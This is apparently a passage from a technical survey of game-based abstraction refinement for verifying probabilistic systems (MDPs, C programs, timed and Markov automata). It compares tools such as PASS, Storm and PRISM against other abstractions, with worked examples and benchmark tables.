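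| Problem | PASS 2.0 (seconds) | PASS 1.0 (seconds) | Result of PASS 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WLAN 1 | 43 | 72 | correct upper bound, lower bound 0 |
| WLAN 2 | 115 | 306 | correct upper bound, lower bound 0 |
| CSMA 1 | 10 | 38 | correct upper bound, lower bound 0 |
| CSMA 2 | 5 | 11 | correct upper bound, lower bound 0 |
| BRP 1 | 27 | 21 | both bounds correct |
| BRP 2 | 1 | 3 | both bounds correct |
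| Sliding window 1 | 18 | 87 | lower bound 90% too low, upper bound 45% too high |
| Sliding window 2 | 2 | 89 | both bounds correct |

PASS 2.0 succeeded on all eight problems and was slower on only one. Wachter and Zhang attribute its speed to the two bounds, which the tool uses to find where the abstraction is imprecise, leading to smaller abstractions. The comparison doesn't include the full game, so it shows the advantage of having both bounds, but not how much precision the menu-based game loses or how much time it saves.

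### Where new predicates come from

A tool that works on program code has to add a predicate to split a group. One way to find a new predicate is to compute the weakest precondition of an existing one, which is the least restrictive condition under which the existing predicate will hold after an update. The tool does this by substituting the update into the predicate. For the update *x′* = *x* − 1 and the predicate *x* ≥ 1, this gives *x* − 1 ≥ 1, or *x* ≥ 2.

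Wachter and Zhang demonstrate the method on a small program in which the policy first sets *x* to either 1,000 or 2. The program then repeats a step that lowers *x* by 1 with probability 0.3 and aborts with probability 0.7. It reaches the target once *x* is 0. The best policy starts from 2 and succeeds with probability 0.3² = 0.09.

| Predicates on *x* | Bounds on the maximum |
|---|---|
| *x* ≥ 1 | [0, 0.3] |
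| *x* ≥ 1, *x* ≥ 2 | [0, 0.09] |
| *x* ≥ 1, *x* ≥ 2, *x* ≥ 3 | [0.09, 0.09] |

When *x* ≥ 1 is the only predicate, the abstraction player can pick *x* = 1 for the upper bound and a larger value for the lower bound. The steps from these two states lead to groups that differ in whether *x* ≥ 1 holds, so the tool adds the precondition of *x* ≥ 1, which is *x* ≥ 2. In the next round it adds *x* ≥ 3 in the same way. It then stops without distinguishing the values from 3 to 1,000, because the chance of success from any of them is at most 0.027, too low to affect the maximum.

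If *x* could only start at 1,000, the true probability would be 0.3<sup>1000</sup>, and each new predicate would multiply the upper bound by 0.3. The tool would stop at *x* ≥ 12, when the bound falls below 10<sup>−6</sup>. Now suppose that each step lowers *x* with certainty. The upper bound is 1 from the beginning, but the lower bound stays at 0 until the tool, adding one predicate at a time, reaches *x* ≥ 1,001. If *x* can start at any positive integer, refinement never ends. As with the infinite counter earlier, under any finite set of predicates the abstraction player can keep picking a value that stays in the group of largest values.

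Predicates can also come from interpolation, which starts from a spurious run, such as one that sets *x* to 0, adds 2 and then passes the test *x* = 1. An interpolant just before the test is a condition that follows from the earlier steps, contradicts the remaining ones and mentions only variables that both parts share. Here, *x* = 2, *x* ≥ 2 and "*x* is even" all qualify. Each removes this run, but they differ in how many other spurious runs they remove, and the solver has no information about which one the rest of the proof requires.

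Kattenbelt reports that he could not use the best interpolation methods in his refinement loop because of the probabilistic behaviour. One obstacle is that a game can be imprecise even if every step is possible in the concrete model. In the five-state example, attempts from a2 and a3 are both possible, so the solver finds no contradiction in either. Preconditions still separate the two states.

### Programs in C

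Kattenbelt's thesis applies the method to ordinary C programs. He, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker first published this approach in 2009. The user marks the uncertain parts of the program with special functions. For example, if a function that writes to unreliable hardware fails once in ten calls on average, the user replaces it with `coin(9,10)`, which returns true with probability 9/10. The function `ndet(n)` returns an arbitrary number below *n*, which the MDP player chooses. Calls to `target()` mark the event of interest, and the tool computes the minimum and maximum probability of reaching such a call. With `cost()`, it can also compute the expected number of times the program passes a given point.

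The predicates describe the program's variables, while the game records the current position in the code exactly. At an ordinary assignment or test, only the abstraction player has a choice, because the outcome depends on values the predicates do not determine. At a call to `coin`, the tool queries the solver about both outcomes together, as in the random walk. Assigning an arbitrary value to a variable can be much harder to handle, because both players may influence the result and the formula may need a separate part for each value the variable can take.

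The main test programs were network clients of about 1,000 lines, with pointers, arrays, function pointers and bit-level arithmetic. According to Kattenbelt, they were far beyond the capabilities of earlier probabilistic tools, whose largest case studies included a Bluetooth model with 10<sup>10</sup> states. These experiments, which include the runs on ping and the network time client described earlier, show that the method works on real code but depends heavily on heuristics.

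Wachter and Zhang ran PASS 2.0 on two of the smaller case studies from 2009 that they could translate into guarded commands. It took 1.3 seconds on Zeroconf and 5 seconds on Herman's protocol, another self-stabilising ring. The C tool had taken 1.97 and 33.5 seconds on a faster machine.

Kattenbelt identifies the computation needed to build the games as one of the main limits on the size of programs that can be verified. In his thesis, he also proposes avoiding this work by rewriting the probabilistic program as an ordinary one and deriving the bounds from a series of yes-or-no questions about it. Existing software verifiers, including those based on interpolation, can answer these questions.

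### Intervals instead of predicates

Esparza and Gaiser (2011), in *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains*, build menu-based games that describe groups of states with abstract domains other than predicates, such as intervals. An abstract state might then be a position in the program and a range for a counter, such as 0 to 99.

A loop that increases a counter would produce the intervals [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on without end. Widening prevents this by replacing a growing interval with a much larger one, such as [0, ∞), after which the loop adds no new intervals. This keeps the game finite but makes it less precise, so refinement works by delaying the widening.

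One example is a program that receives up to 100 packets over a connection that breaks with probability 0.01 at each packet. If it breaks before the first packet arrives, the environment either reports a failure or lets the program start again. The full MDP has more than 400 states. The minimum probability of failure is 0 and the maximum is 0.01. Immediate widening gives the bounds [0, 1] for the minimum and [0.01, 1] for the maximum. Delaying widening until the second pass through the loop gives [0, 0.01] for the minimum and exactly 0.01 for the maximum.

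Esparza and Gaiser choose where to delay widening by multiplying the gap at each abstract state by the probability of the path leading to it, then picking the states with the highest products. On Zeroconf, this rule did poorly by itself, and delaying all widenings down to a certain depth worked better.

Intervals can succeed where predicate refinement fails. In one test program, a variable *c* never exceeds 1 while a loop counter *i* rises above 100, and the condition *c* ≤ 100 is enough to rule out a failure after the loop. PASS kept generating conditions that compared *c* with multiples of *i*, and had not finished after ten minutes. The interval version found the exact answer in under ten seconds. When Esparza and Gaiser gave PASS the extra predicate *i* > 3 by hand, it needed only three refinements.

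Another program starts a variable at 0 or 1 with equal probability and then adds or subtracts 5 an arbitrary number of times. The target requires the variable to end at 1, which is possible only if it started at 1, because its remainder after division by 5 never changes. A domain that records such remainders gave precise bounds after one iteration, while PASS had only reached [0.5, 0.7] after ten minutes. On Zeroconf, PASS did better than the interval domain, and Esparza and Gaiser stress that programs on which predicates do better are just as easy to find.

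### Later work on program analysis

In *Towards Abstraction-based Probabilistic Program Analysis* (*Acta Cybernetica*), Szekeres and Majzik apply several techniques from ordinary software verification to the full game. They implemented the techniques in Theta, an open-source verification framework, and tested them on a subset of the 2009 C benchmarks with a limit of six minutes per run.

Merging consecutive statements without randomness or arbitrary values into single steps gave the clearest gain, because it leaves fewer positions in the game. With merging, 240 combinations of program and settings finished in time, compared with 154 without it.

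They also tried tracking some variables exactly and ignoring the others, which often lets the tool calculate the next state directly instead of calling a solver. If a step could produce more values than a fixed limit, the tool records the value as unknown. With a limit of two, this method solved more tasks than any other domain they tested, including predicates.

Cartesian abstraction, which computes abstract steps with less computation, was less successful. For each predicate separately, it determines whether a step must make the predicate true or must make it false, and otherwise records it as unknown. It therefore loses dependencies between predicates, such as the fact that exactly one of two conditions must hold. Szekeres and Majzik prove that the bounds stay valid, but the refinement loop often got stuck because the step calculation discarded the information that a new predicate was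 supposed to add.

They also replaced standard value iteration with the safer method described earlier, which computes bounds from both sides. In their example, standard value iteration stops too early and makes one group appear to have a gap of more than 3/8, although its two bounds are equal. A rule that refines the group with the widest gap would then choose that group. The safer method took about as long as the standard one when the tool used the best rule for choosing which group to refine, but could be unacceptably slow with other rules.

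### Storm's abstraction engine

The model checker Storm has had such a method since the 2010s. *Accelerating Predicate Abstraction for Probabilistic Automata* (Bohlender, 2014) presents a prototype for it that builds and solves menu-based games entirely with decision diagrams, whereas PASS stored part of its data explicitly. With optimisations such as leaving out predicates that a command cannot affect, the prototype was comparable in speed to PASS.

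As of December 2025, Storm's *Engines* page still listed abstraction refinement as one of the program's five engines and recommended it for well-structured models that are very large or infinite. It was the only engine listed as suitable for infinite models. It supports only discrete-time models and reachability questions, so it cannot compute expected times or costs. It needs the SMT solver MathSAT to enumerate solutions and produce interpolants, and users have to set up Storm with MathSAT support by hand.

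Storm's exploration engine is an alternative for large but finite models. It examines only the parts of the model that contribute most to the answer, without grouping states. This works well if those parts are small and the user needs only modest precision. PRISM uses game-based abstraction in its engine for models with real-time clocks.

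## Choosing between a game and simpler abstractions

Building and solving a game takes more work than doing the same for an MDP, and some claims don't need the game's extra precision. In the five-state example, merging the two players into one gives the same outer bounds as the game, 0 and 0.8, so it proves the same claims about all policies. Whether a simpler method is enough depends on the claim and on how the model's states differ.

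### Merging only identical states

Bisimulation minimisation first separates the target states from the rest. It then repeatedly splits groups whose states have different sets of lifted choices, until no group needs splitting. Each final group becomes one state of an ordinary MDP with exactly the same probabilities as the original.

In the version of the five-state example with 1,000 copies of a3, one round of splitting separates a1, a2, fail and the copies. The value-based refinement loop reaches the same groups but has to solve three games.

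Bisimulation also makes it easier to check several properties of one model. The refinement loop tailors its groups to one target set, whereas a bisimulation quotient preserves every formula of PCTL, a logic that allows nested statements about probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.9, the system reaches a state from which it fails with probability at most 0.01". One quotient is enough to check all such formulas, provided that the first partition separates all the states that the formulas distinguish.

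Dehnert and colleagues point out that a tool can also minimise each component of a system before combining them, so it may never have to build the full model. Some tools look only for symmetries, such as interchangeable processes, which takes less computation than finding all bisimilar states but can leave a larger quotient.

Bisimulation does not help when states differ slightly, like the 1,000 states whose success probabilities range from 0.2 to 0.200999. A user who accepts an error of 0.001 can group them all together, but then the abstraction has to produce bounds instead of an exact value.

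### A plain MDP and its counterexamples

D'Argenio and colleagues built their 2001 tool, RAPTURE, on the plain MDP abstraction, which gives only a lower bound on the minimum reachability probability and an upper bound on the maximum. To prove that no policy fails with probability above *p*, RAPTURE refines the partition until the upper bound on the maximum falls below *p*. If the claim is false, the bound never falls below *p*, and refinement can end only when no block of the partition can be split further.

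Probabilistic CEGAR, which Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang introduced in 2008, can also refute claims. (CEGAR stands for counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.) When the upper bound exceeds *p*, the tool takes the policy behind it and lists the paths by which this policy reaches the target, starting with the most probable. For each path, an SMT solver checks whether the concrete program can follow it. The tool adds up the probabilities of the real paths and of the spurious ones. It stops in one of two cases:

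- The real paths have a total probability above *p*, so the claim is false.
- The policy's probability in the abstract model, minus the total of the spurious paths, is at most *p*. The counterexample is then spurious, and the tool adds a predicate to rule it out.

In the five-state example, moving once from a1 and then trying reaches goal with probability 0.8, so the claim that no policy from a1 exceeds 0.6 is false. With a1, a2 and a3 in one group, the abstract MDP also gives 0.8, but for a policy that tries immediately. In the program version of the example, the "try" command has three updates that lead to goal.

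| Update of "try" | Probability | Possible from a1? |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in every position | 0.2 | yes |
| Succeeds if *i* ≤ 2 | 0.3 | yes |
| Succeeds if *i* = 2 | 0.3 | no |

The last path is spurious. Without it, the counterexample has probability at most 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is too low to refute the claim. The solver can then supply a predicate such as *i* ≤ 1, which puts a1 in its own group. The next abstract policy moves first and then tries. All three paths are now possible and their probabilities add up to 0.8, which refutes the claim.

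With the same groups, {a1} and {a2, a3}, the game gives the interval [0.5, 0.8] for a1, which is not yet enough to settle the claim. Checking a whole path preserves the link between consecutive steps, which the game discards after every round. A counterexample can therefore refute a false claim on a coarser partition than a game needs.

However, the number of paths can be very large. One example is the machine that at each step fails with probability 0.001, finishes with probability 0.001 and otherwise carries on. It fails in half of all runs, but refuting the claim that it fails with probability at most 0.4 takes 804 paths, the longest with 804 steps. Value iteration on a game also needs 804 passes before its lower bound exceeds 0.4, but each pass is a small calculation rather than a solver query. If the machine had two ways of carrying on, each with probability 0.499, the number of paths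 would double with every additional step, but value iteration would still need 804 passes.

A finite set of paths is always enough to refute a false claim of the form "at most *p*", but not always enough for "below *p*". For example, no finite set of paths refutes the claim that the machine fails with probability below 0.5, because any such set leaves out some of the failure probability.

Chadha and Viswanathan extended the approach to a larger part of PCTL. According to Kattenbelt and colleagues, Chadha and Viswanathan observed that sets of paths cannot express counterexamples to some of these formulas, and used small MDPs as counterexamples instead. They gave algorithms for the whole loop but did not implement them.

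The first version of the tool PASS used probabilistic CEGAR, and the second used the menu-based game. Kattenbelt and colleagues report that the switch to games made PASS faster and its abstractions smaller. Wachter and Zhang attribute these improvements to having two bounds.

### Going back to the concrete states one region at a time

Magnifying-lens abstraction, which de Alfaro and Roy published in 2007, also groups states but doesn't build an abstract model. It stores a lower and an upper bound for each group, or region. It runs value iteration on the concrete states of one region at a time, using the stored bounds for the other regions, and keeps only the smallest and largest results as that region's new bounds. It repeats this until the bounds settle, and splits regions whose bounds are too far apart.

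In the five-state example, this method gives tighter bounds on the minimum than the game. Magnifying the region {a1, a2, a3} shows that a3 has to try, with value 0.2, and that a1 and a2 can do no better than move towards a3. The smallest and largest results are both 0.2, whereas the game gives [0, 0.2] because its token can keep moving forever. The method tracks concrete states within a region and discards this information only when a run leaves the region. For the maximum, both the method and the game give [0.2, 0.8] because the states' true values span that range.

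The magnifying lens saves memory but not time, since it has to visit every concrete state. Its memory savings are also limited. At any time it stores bounds for all *k* regions and a value for every state of the region under the lens. If *N* states divide evenly into *k* regions, this comes to

$$k + \frac{N}{k} \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{N}.$$

Using fewer, larger regions reduces the first term but increases the second. The number of groups in a game has no such lower limit. For the Zeroconf protocol, the two compare as follows.

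| Hosts, addresses | Concrete states | Lowest possible total for the lens | Groups in the final game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 32 | 26,121 | 323 | 699 |
| 4, 128 | 98,889 | 629 | 680 |
| 8, 128 | 2,092,513 | 2,893 | 855 |

These totals are not exact measures of memory, because a game also has to store its distributions. On the smallest of these models, Kattenbelt and colleagues compare their game with de Alfaro and Roy's published result. The lens used 131 regions, the largest with 1,005 states, for a total of 1,136. This is well above the minimum of 323 because the regions were uneven, with an average of 199 states. The value-based game ended with 699 groups.

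Kattenbelt and colleagues describe this as a comparison at the same accuracy, 10<sup>−3</sup>, but their results table lists the 699 groups under a stricter tolerance of 10<sup>−4</sup>. If the table is right, the comparison slightly understates the game's advantage.

Magnifying-lens abstraction suits models in which nearby states have similar probabilities, such as a robot's position on a fine grid. If every position has slightly different probabilities, the game gives each its own vertex and saves little, while magnifying-lens abstraction keeps only a few values in memory at a time. It cannot handle infinite models, because it has to visit every state.

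### Intervals in place of the second player

An interval MDP gives each transition a range of possible probabilities instead of a single number. To build one from a partition, a tool stores, for each group and action, the lowest and highest probability with which any state in the group moves to each other group. All the states in a group must have the same actions available, so the tool first splits any group whose states have different actions.

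A verifier can use the same idea on a Markov chain, a model without choices. In an example from Dehnert and colleagues, one state moves to a certain successor with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.8, so the merged state moves there with a probability in [0.5, 0.8]. It is then true that this probability is at least 0.3, false that it is at least 0.9, and unknown whether it is at least 0.7.

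In an interval MDP, the MDP player chooses an action and an opponent then chooses any distribution that fits the intervals. To make the value low, the opponent gives every successor its lowest probability, then distributes the remaining probability starting with the successor of lowest value, filling each up to its highest probability before moving to the next. To make the value high, the opponent starts with the successor of highest value instead. An interval MDP therefore gives a lower and an upper bound on both the minimum and the maximum, as a game does.

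These bounds can be looser than the game's because the intervals lose information. Consider a group of two states, s and t, with one action each. From s, the probabilities of moving to the next three groups are (0.5, 0.5, 0), and from t they are (0, 0.5, 0.5). The intervals are [0, 0.5] for the first group, exactly 0.5 for the second and [0, 0.5] for the third. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the distributions that fit are

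$$(x,\; 0.5,\; 0.5 - x) \quad \text{with } 0 \le x \le 0.5.$$

These are exactly the mixtures of the two original distributions. The value of a mixture always lies between the values of those two distributions, so this abstraction loses no precision.

Now give each state two actions, which have the same two distributions in opposite order.

| | Action α | Action β |
|---|---|---|
| State s | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |
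| State t | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Intervals for the group | ([0, 0.5], 0.5, [0, 0.5]) | ([0, 0.5], 0.5, [0, 0.5]) |

Suppose that the first group is the target and that the other two never lead to it. Action α in s and action β in t each reach the target with probability 0.5. The game gives exactly 0.5 for the maximum probability of reaching the target, because the MDP player sees which state the abstraction player has picked and chooses α in s and β in t. In the interval MDP, the two actions look the same, and the opponent can respond to either one with the distribution (0, 0.5, 0.5). Its lower bound is therefore 0, while its upper bound is 0.5.

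The lower bound of 0 is correct for the policies that an interval MDP can produce. Such a policy uses one action for the whole group, so it never reaches the target from one of the two states. A policy from the game can use different actions for states in the same group.

Intervals can also fail to capture how the probabilities within a single action depend on each other. Suppose that one state moves to four groups with probabilities (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) and another with (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), and that only the first two groups lead to the target, both with certainty. Each state reaches the target with probability 0.5, and the game gives this exact value. With intervals, every group has the range [0, 0.5], so the opponent may choose (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), although no concrete state has either distribution. The resulting bounds are 0 and 1.

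The bounds from an interval MDP are never tighter than those from a menu-based game on the same groups and actions, because the MDP player chooses first in both models and the intervals allow every distribution the abstraction player could pick in the menu-based game, and possibly more. The full game's bounds are at least as tight as those from the menu-based game.

An interval MDP is smaller than a game when many states differ only in their probabilities. For the 1,000 states with success probabilities from 0.2 to 0.200999, the game stores 1,000 distributions, while the interval MDP stores one action with a success probability in [0.2, 0.200999] and gives the same bounds. If a probability depends on an unbounded variable, a group can contain infinitely many distributions, which makes the ordinary game infinite. Dehnert and colleagues mention constraint Markov games as a solution. In these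 games, a player picks a distribution that satisfies a set of conditions instead of choosing from a list. Intervals can also represent probabilities estimated from data.

### Games with required and possible moves

The modal stochastic games of Katoen and Sher keep both players but use fewer vertices. In the ordinary game, concrete states share a vertex of the MDP player only if their sets of lifted choices are identical. A modal game can merge vertices with different choices. It marks a choice as required if every merged state has it, and as possible if at least one of them does.

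Both players may use all possible choices when they cooperate, but when they are opponents, the MDP player may use only the required ones, because any other choice is unavailable in some of the merged states.

In the five-state example, a1 and a2 both have "move", but their attempts succeed with different probabilities. Merging their vertices makes "move" required and both attempts possible. The bounds for the group {a1, a2, a3} are as follows.

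| Bound | Ordinary game | Modal game with a1 and a2 merged |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, on the minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Upper, on the minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lower, on the maximum | 0.2 | 0 |
| Upper, on the maximum | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Merging loses no precision for the minimum probability of reaching the goal, because an MDP player trying to avoid the goal would move anyway. To maximize that probability, the player needs the attempts, but it can no longer count on them after merging, so the lower bound on the maximum falls to 0.

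Katoen and Sher give a larger example in which the modal game has 5 vertices for the MDP player and 17 transitions, compared with 8 vertices and 26 transitions in the ordinary game. The modal game bounds the true maximum within [0.5, 1], and the ordinary game bounds it within [0.75, 1].

Katoen and Sher's refinement uses two nested loops. The inner loop splits the MDP player's merged vertices until further splits cannot change the bounds. The modal game is then as precise as the ordinary game for the same groups, and never larger. If the bounds are still too far apart, the outer loop splits the groups of states. Splitting a group in two may take more steps than splitting it into three or four, as Kattenbelt and colleagues do, but it tends to give smaller models. Katoen and Sher did not implement the method, so how much time it saves in practice is still unknown.

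Sher (2015), in *Abstraction and Refinement of Probabilistic Automata using Modal Stochastic Games*, shows that modal games also let a verifier abstract components separately and then combine them. He argues that an abstraction can be more precise than the ordinary game if it may relate whole distributions to one another instead of single states. This is consistent with Wachter and Zhang's proof that the game is the most precise abstraction among methods that keep one number per group of states.

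### Comparing abstractions on the same groups

*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, from July 2026, compares games with simpler abstractions built from the same partitions. One of its examples is an electric taxi that has to deliver a passenger before its battery runs out. The model has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid and about 10 million on a 100 × 100 grid. Many of these states differ in ways that do not matter for the property. For example, the passenger's status is irrelevant if the property is only about whether the battery will run out.

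Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, who developed the method, used three ways to turn the causes (the minimal sets of conditions that guarantee an outcome) into groups.

- A one-shot partition puts states in the same group if they meet the same causes.
- An iterative partition does this for several slices of the state space in turn, beginning with the states that are sure to reach the target.
- A causal-graph partition removes any variable that appears in no cause and leaves the rest unchanged.

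From each partition, they built a game, an interval MDP and an averaged MDP. The averaged MDP takes the equally weighted mean of the probabilities of the states in each group. It is an ordinary MDP with a single answer, but that answer is not a guaranteed bound on the true value. In the five-state example, the group {a1, a2} has an average success probability of 0.65 for "try". "Move" is worth less, since it leads back to the group or on to a3 with probability 0.5 each. The averaged model therefore gives a maximum of 0.65, although the true value is 0.8 in both states.

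The policy from this averaged model always tries, which succeeds with probability 0.5 from a1. The game and the interval MDP lead to the same policy for these groups, but they also give the interval [0.5, 0.8], so the user knows that a better policy may exist.

The evaluation used standard benchmarks whose small versions have roughly 10<sup>4</sup> states. It measured the size of the abstraction relative to the model, the width of the interval, and how far the resulting policy fell short of the best one, on a scale from 0 for an optimal policy to 1 for the worst possible.

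| Partition | Result |
|---|---|
| One-shot | kept less than 20% of the states on 13 of 14 benchmarks |
| Iterative | narrow intervals on 10 of 14 benchmarks, good policies on 5 |
| Causal graph | no reduction at all on 38% of the benchmarks, which the comparison then left out |

Removing whole variables often failed because every variable mattered in some states. Iterative partitions gave the tightest bounds but took the most computation.

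On these benchmarks, with the same partition, games mostly gave narrower intervals than interval MDPs, often of width 0. The two often gave policies of similar quality, so the second player improved the guarantees more than the policies. Averaged MDPs often led to nearly optimal policies but sometimes to very bad ones, and nothing in the result showed when this had happened.

The results measure the quality of the abstractions, not the total time saved, because the method first has to solve the whole MDP. On larger models, some searches for causes had not finished after 12 hours. Causes found on small models reduced larger versions to less than 20% of their size, but the policies often became worse. The policies remained close to optimal on several models and were as bad as possible on others.

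The method worked best when large parts of some variables' ranges were irrelevant to the property. It did poorly on artificial models in which the outcome depended on a single state. On those models, the search could find a single cause, which left only two abstract states.

### Which method for which claim

An MDP that fits easily in memory needs no abstraction, since in the 2010 experiments a direct check was faster than the refinement loop on all the largest models. For larger models, the choice depends on which bounds the claim requires and how the states differ. Methods can also be combined, for example by minimising each component with bisimulation before building a game.

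| Claim or aim | Structure of the model | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Many different properties, exact values | Symmetric components, many identical states | Bisimulation minimisation |
| No policy exceeds *p*, or every policy achieves at least *p*; the claim is probably true | Any structure that a coarse partition captures well | Plain MDP, refined until its bound is tight enough |
| No policy exceeds *p*; the claim is probably false | A few short runs make up most of the failure probability | Plain MDP with counterexamples |
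| No policy exceeds *p*; the claim is probably false | Failures spread over many long runs | Game |
| Some policy achieves at least *p*, or bounds on both the minimum and the maximum | Many states share the same sets of choices | Full game |
| The same | Many commands available in each group | Menu-based game |
| The same | States with the same actions but slightly different probabilities | Interval MDP |
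| Bounds on a finite model that is too large to hold in memory | Nearby states have similar values, but few behave alike | Magnifying-lens abstraction |
| A good policy, without a guarantee from the abstraction | Large parts of the variables are irrelevant to the property | Averaged MDP, followed by a separate check of the policy |

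## Timed, continuous and partially observed systems

The models so far have countably many states. Clocks, positions and speeds take real values, so a model that includes them has uncountably many. A game for such a model can still be finite, because it needs only finitely many groups of states and finitely many behaviours within each group. Partially observed systems raise a different problem, because the agent cannot tell some states apart, however the verifier partitions them.

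### Clocks

A probabilistic timed automaton has a finite set of locations and a few real-valued clocks that run at the same speed. Conditions on the clocks determine how long the system may stay in a location and when it may take an action. Each action leads to a randomly chosen location and may reset some of the clocks to 0. *Model Checking for Probabilistic Timed Automata*, by Norman, Parker and Sproston, gives the example of a device that sends a message over an unreliable link. The device sends between 1 and 2 time units after an attempt begins, and the message is lost with probability 0.1. A new attempt begins 8 units after the previous one, and the device can give up only when between 20 and 25 units have passed in total. The third attempt ends at time 24, so the device gives up only after three losses, with probability at most 0.001.

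A state of a probabilistic timed automaton consists of a location and the exact reading of every clock, and a policy chooses when to act as well as which action to take. *Stochastic Games for Verification of Probabilistic Timed Automata* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2009) applied the game abstraction to these models. Each group of states is a location together with a zone, a set of clock readings described by simple constraints such as *x* = *y* or *y* < *x* − 2.

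To find the first groups, the tool starts in the initial location, lets time pass, applies every possible action and records the resulting zone, then repeats from each new zone. It drops constraints containing numbers above the largest constant in the model, which leaves only finitely many zones. The groups must cover all the states but, unlike those of a partition, may overlap.

The example in the 2009 paper has two clocks, *x* and *y*, which both start at 0. The description below omits actions that do not help to reach the target.

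| Location | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Start | at any time, go to "left" with probability 0.6, or to "right" with probability 0.4, resetting *x* |
| Left | go to the target if *x* = 0 |
| Right | go to the target if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 |

If the system leaves the start at time 0, it can reach the target from "left" but not from "right". If it leaves at time 1, the opposite holds. No departure time works for both, so the maximum probability of reaching the target is 0.6. The abstraction that merges the two players gives an upper bound of 1, because its single player can choose the departure time after arriving, using time 0 in "left" and time 1 in "right".

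In the game, the abstraction player picks a set of transitions, and the MDP player picks one transition from it. The abstraction player can pick a set if, for some clock readings in the zone, it contains exactly the transitions that the system can take after waiting for a suitable time. In "left", where the first zone is *x* = *y*, the abstraction player can decide that both clocks read 0, which makes the target reachable, or that they read more than 0, which makes it unreachable. The first game therefore gives the bounds [0, 1].

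Refinement splits the zones with the strategy-based method, and three splits make the example exact.

| Newly separated readings | Bounds on the maximum |
|---|---|
| none | [0, 1] |
| In "left": both clocks at 0 | [0, 1] |
| In the start location: both clocks at 0 | [0.6, 1] |
| In "right": *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 | [0.6, 0.6] |

Refinement on a probabilistic timed automaton always ends with the exact answer, even with a tolerance of 0, unlike refinement on the infinite counter described earlier. This is because clock readings fall into finitely many classes, called regions, whose members behave alike except for the exact length of their delays. Listing all the regions would also give an exact finite model, but Norman and colleagues say such models are usually too large to be practical.

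Kwiatkowska and colleagues compared the games with two other exact methods on seven models, with a limit of one hour per run. The digital clocks method lets time pass only in whole units, which yields an ordinary finite MDP. Backwards reachability starts from the target and finds the zones that can lead to it. The table gives times in seconds for the largest instance of six of the models.

| Model | Refinement steps | States in the final game | Games | Backwards reachability | Digital clocks |
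|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSMA/CD | 10 | 239,298 | 431 | over 3,600 | not applicable |
| CSMA/CD, simplified | 76 | 79,608 | 448 | 1,436 | 1,952 |
| FireWire | 34 | 10,252 | 83 | over 3,600 | out of memory |
| FireWire, simplified | 40 | 9,059 | 26.1 | 26.4 | 149 |
| Zeroconf | 17 | 670 | 0.73 | 4.77 | 2.92 |
| Non-repudiation, dishonest recipient | 7 | 49,622 | 218 | 1,607 | not applicable |

The games were the fastest method in every run, even though the times for digital clocks exclude building the model. Backwards reachability usually produced smaller models, with 640 states for the simplified FireWire protocol against 9,059 in the game, but its operations on zones take more computation. The amount of computation depends on the number of clocks, which is why games and backwards reachability took almost the same time on the simplified model, which has two clocks instead of the full model's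 seven.

This lead did not last. According to Norman and colleagues, later optimisations made backwards reachability faster than the games in many cases. The game method kept an advantage in the models and questions it can handle. PRISM offers all three methods, and each has its own restrictions:

- The games engine computes minimum and maximum probabilities of reaching a target, with or without a time limit, as PRISM's *Real-time Models* explains. It does not support expected rewards, although Kwiatkowska and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the method would extend easily to rewards attached to transitions.
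- The backwards engine handles similar questions, but only for maximum probabilities.
- The digital clocks engine answers more kinds of question, including expected rewards, but a model may only use conditions such as *x* ≤ 5, not *x* < 5.

Of the three engines, only the games engine can therefore compute a minimum probability for a model with strict inequalities. Norman and colleagues used it on a protocol that prevents a recipient from denying that it received a message. The sender splits the message into a random number of parts, and the recipient must acknowledge each part before the next one follows. A dishonest recipient can stop acknowledging at any point, and it gains an advantage if it already holds the last part. Each part is the last with probability *p*, and they confirmed that a recipient that can cheat only by stopping early gains an advantage with probability at most *p*. Raising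 *p* shortens honest runs but makes cheating more likely to succeed.

PRISM's *Computation engines* still listed the games engine in 2024, and the current version of PRISM, 4.11, is dated October 2026. *Verification and Control of Turn-Based Probabilistic Real-Time Games* (2019), a later paper by the same researchers, covers timed systems with two players, where the second player is part of the system rather than a result of merging states.

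### Random delays

In a timed automaton, the policy chooses how long to wait, whereas some delays are random in a Markov automaton, the model that Braitling and colleagues abstract. In a probabilistic state of a Markov automaton, the policy picks an action, which takes no time and leads to a random next state. In a Markovian state, the system waits for an exponentially distributed time before it moves on. If a Markovian state has two transitions with rates of 2 and 1 per hour, the system leaves it within an hour with probability 1 − e<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 0.95, and when it leaves, it takes the first transition with probability 2/3.

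Every group contains states of only one kind. For probabilistic states, Braitling and colleagues use the menu-based game. Markovian states have no actions for the MDP player to pick, so the abstraction player chooses among the different sets of lifted rates in the group. Braitling and colleagues expect the usual bounds to hold and say the proof resembles those for MDPs, but do not give it.

The question they study is the maximum probability of reaching a goal within a time limit. A policy for this has to take the remaining time into account, because close to the deadline a risky quick action may be better than a reliable slow one. The tool cuts the time limit into *n* short steps of length δ and assumes that at most one random delay ends in each step. If λ is the highest rate in the game, the resulting error is at most

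$$\frac{n(\lambda\delta)^2}{2}.$$

With a time limit of 1 and a highest rate of 10, limiting the error to 0.01 takes 5,000 time steps, while limiting it to 0.5 takes 100. The loop therefore starts at low precision. It refines the groups while the gap is too wide, and shortens the time steps only when the gap is small enough but the possible error from the steps is still too large.

Merging can also create loops that take no time. If a chain of three probabilistic states forms one group, the token can circle in that group infinitely often, as it did with "move" in the five-state example. Such a loop can reduce the lower bound to 0, but Braitling and colleagues don't remove it because refinement eventually does.

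They tested 18 models of three systems: a grid of four processors, a server that polls two stations, and the Google File System. The table gives a selection, with times in minutes and seconds and a limit of five hours.

| Model | Probability | Concrete states | Direct computation | States in the final game | Refinement loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor grid, 4 tasks, processor active | 1.000 | 31,832 | over 300:00 | 9 | 0:58 |
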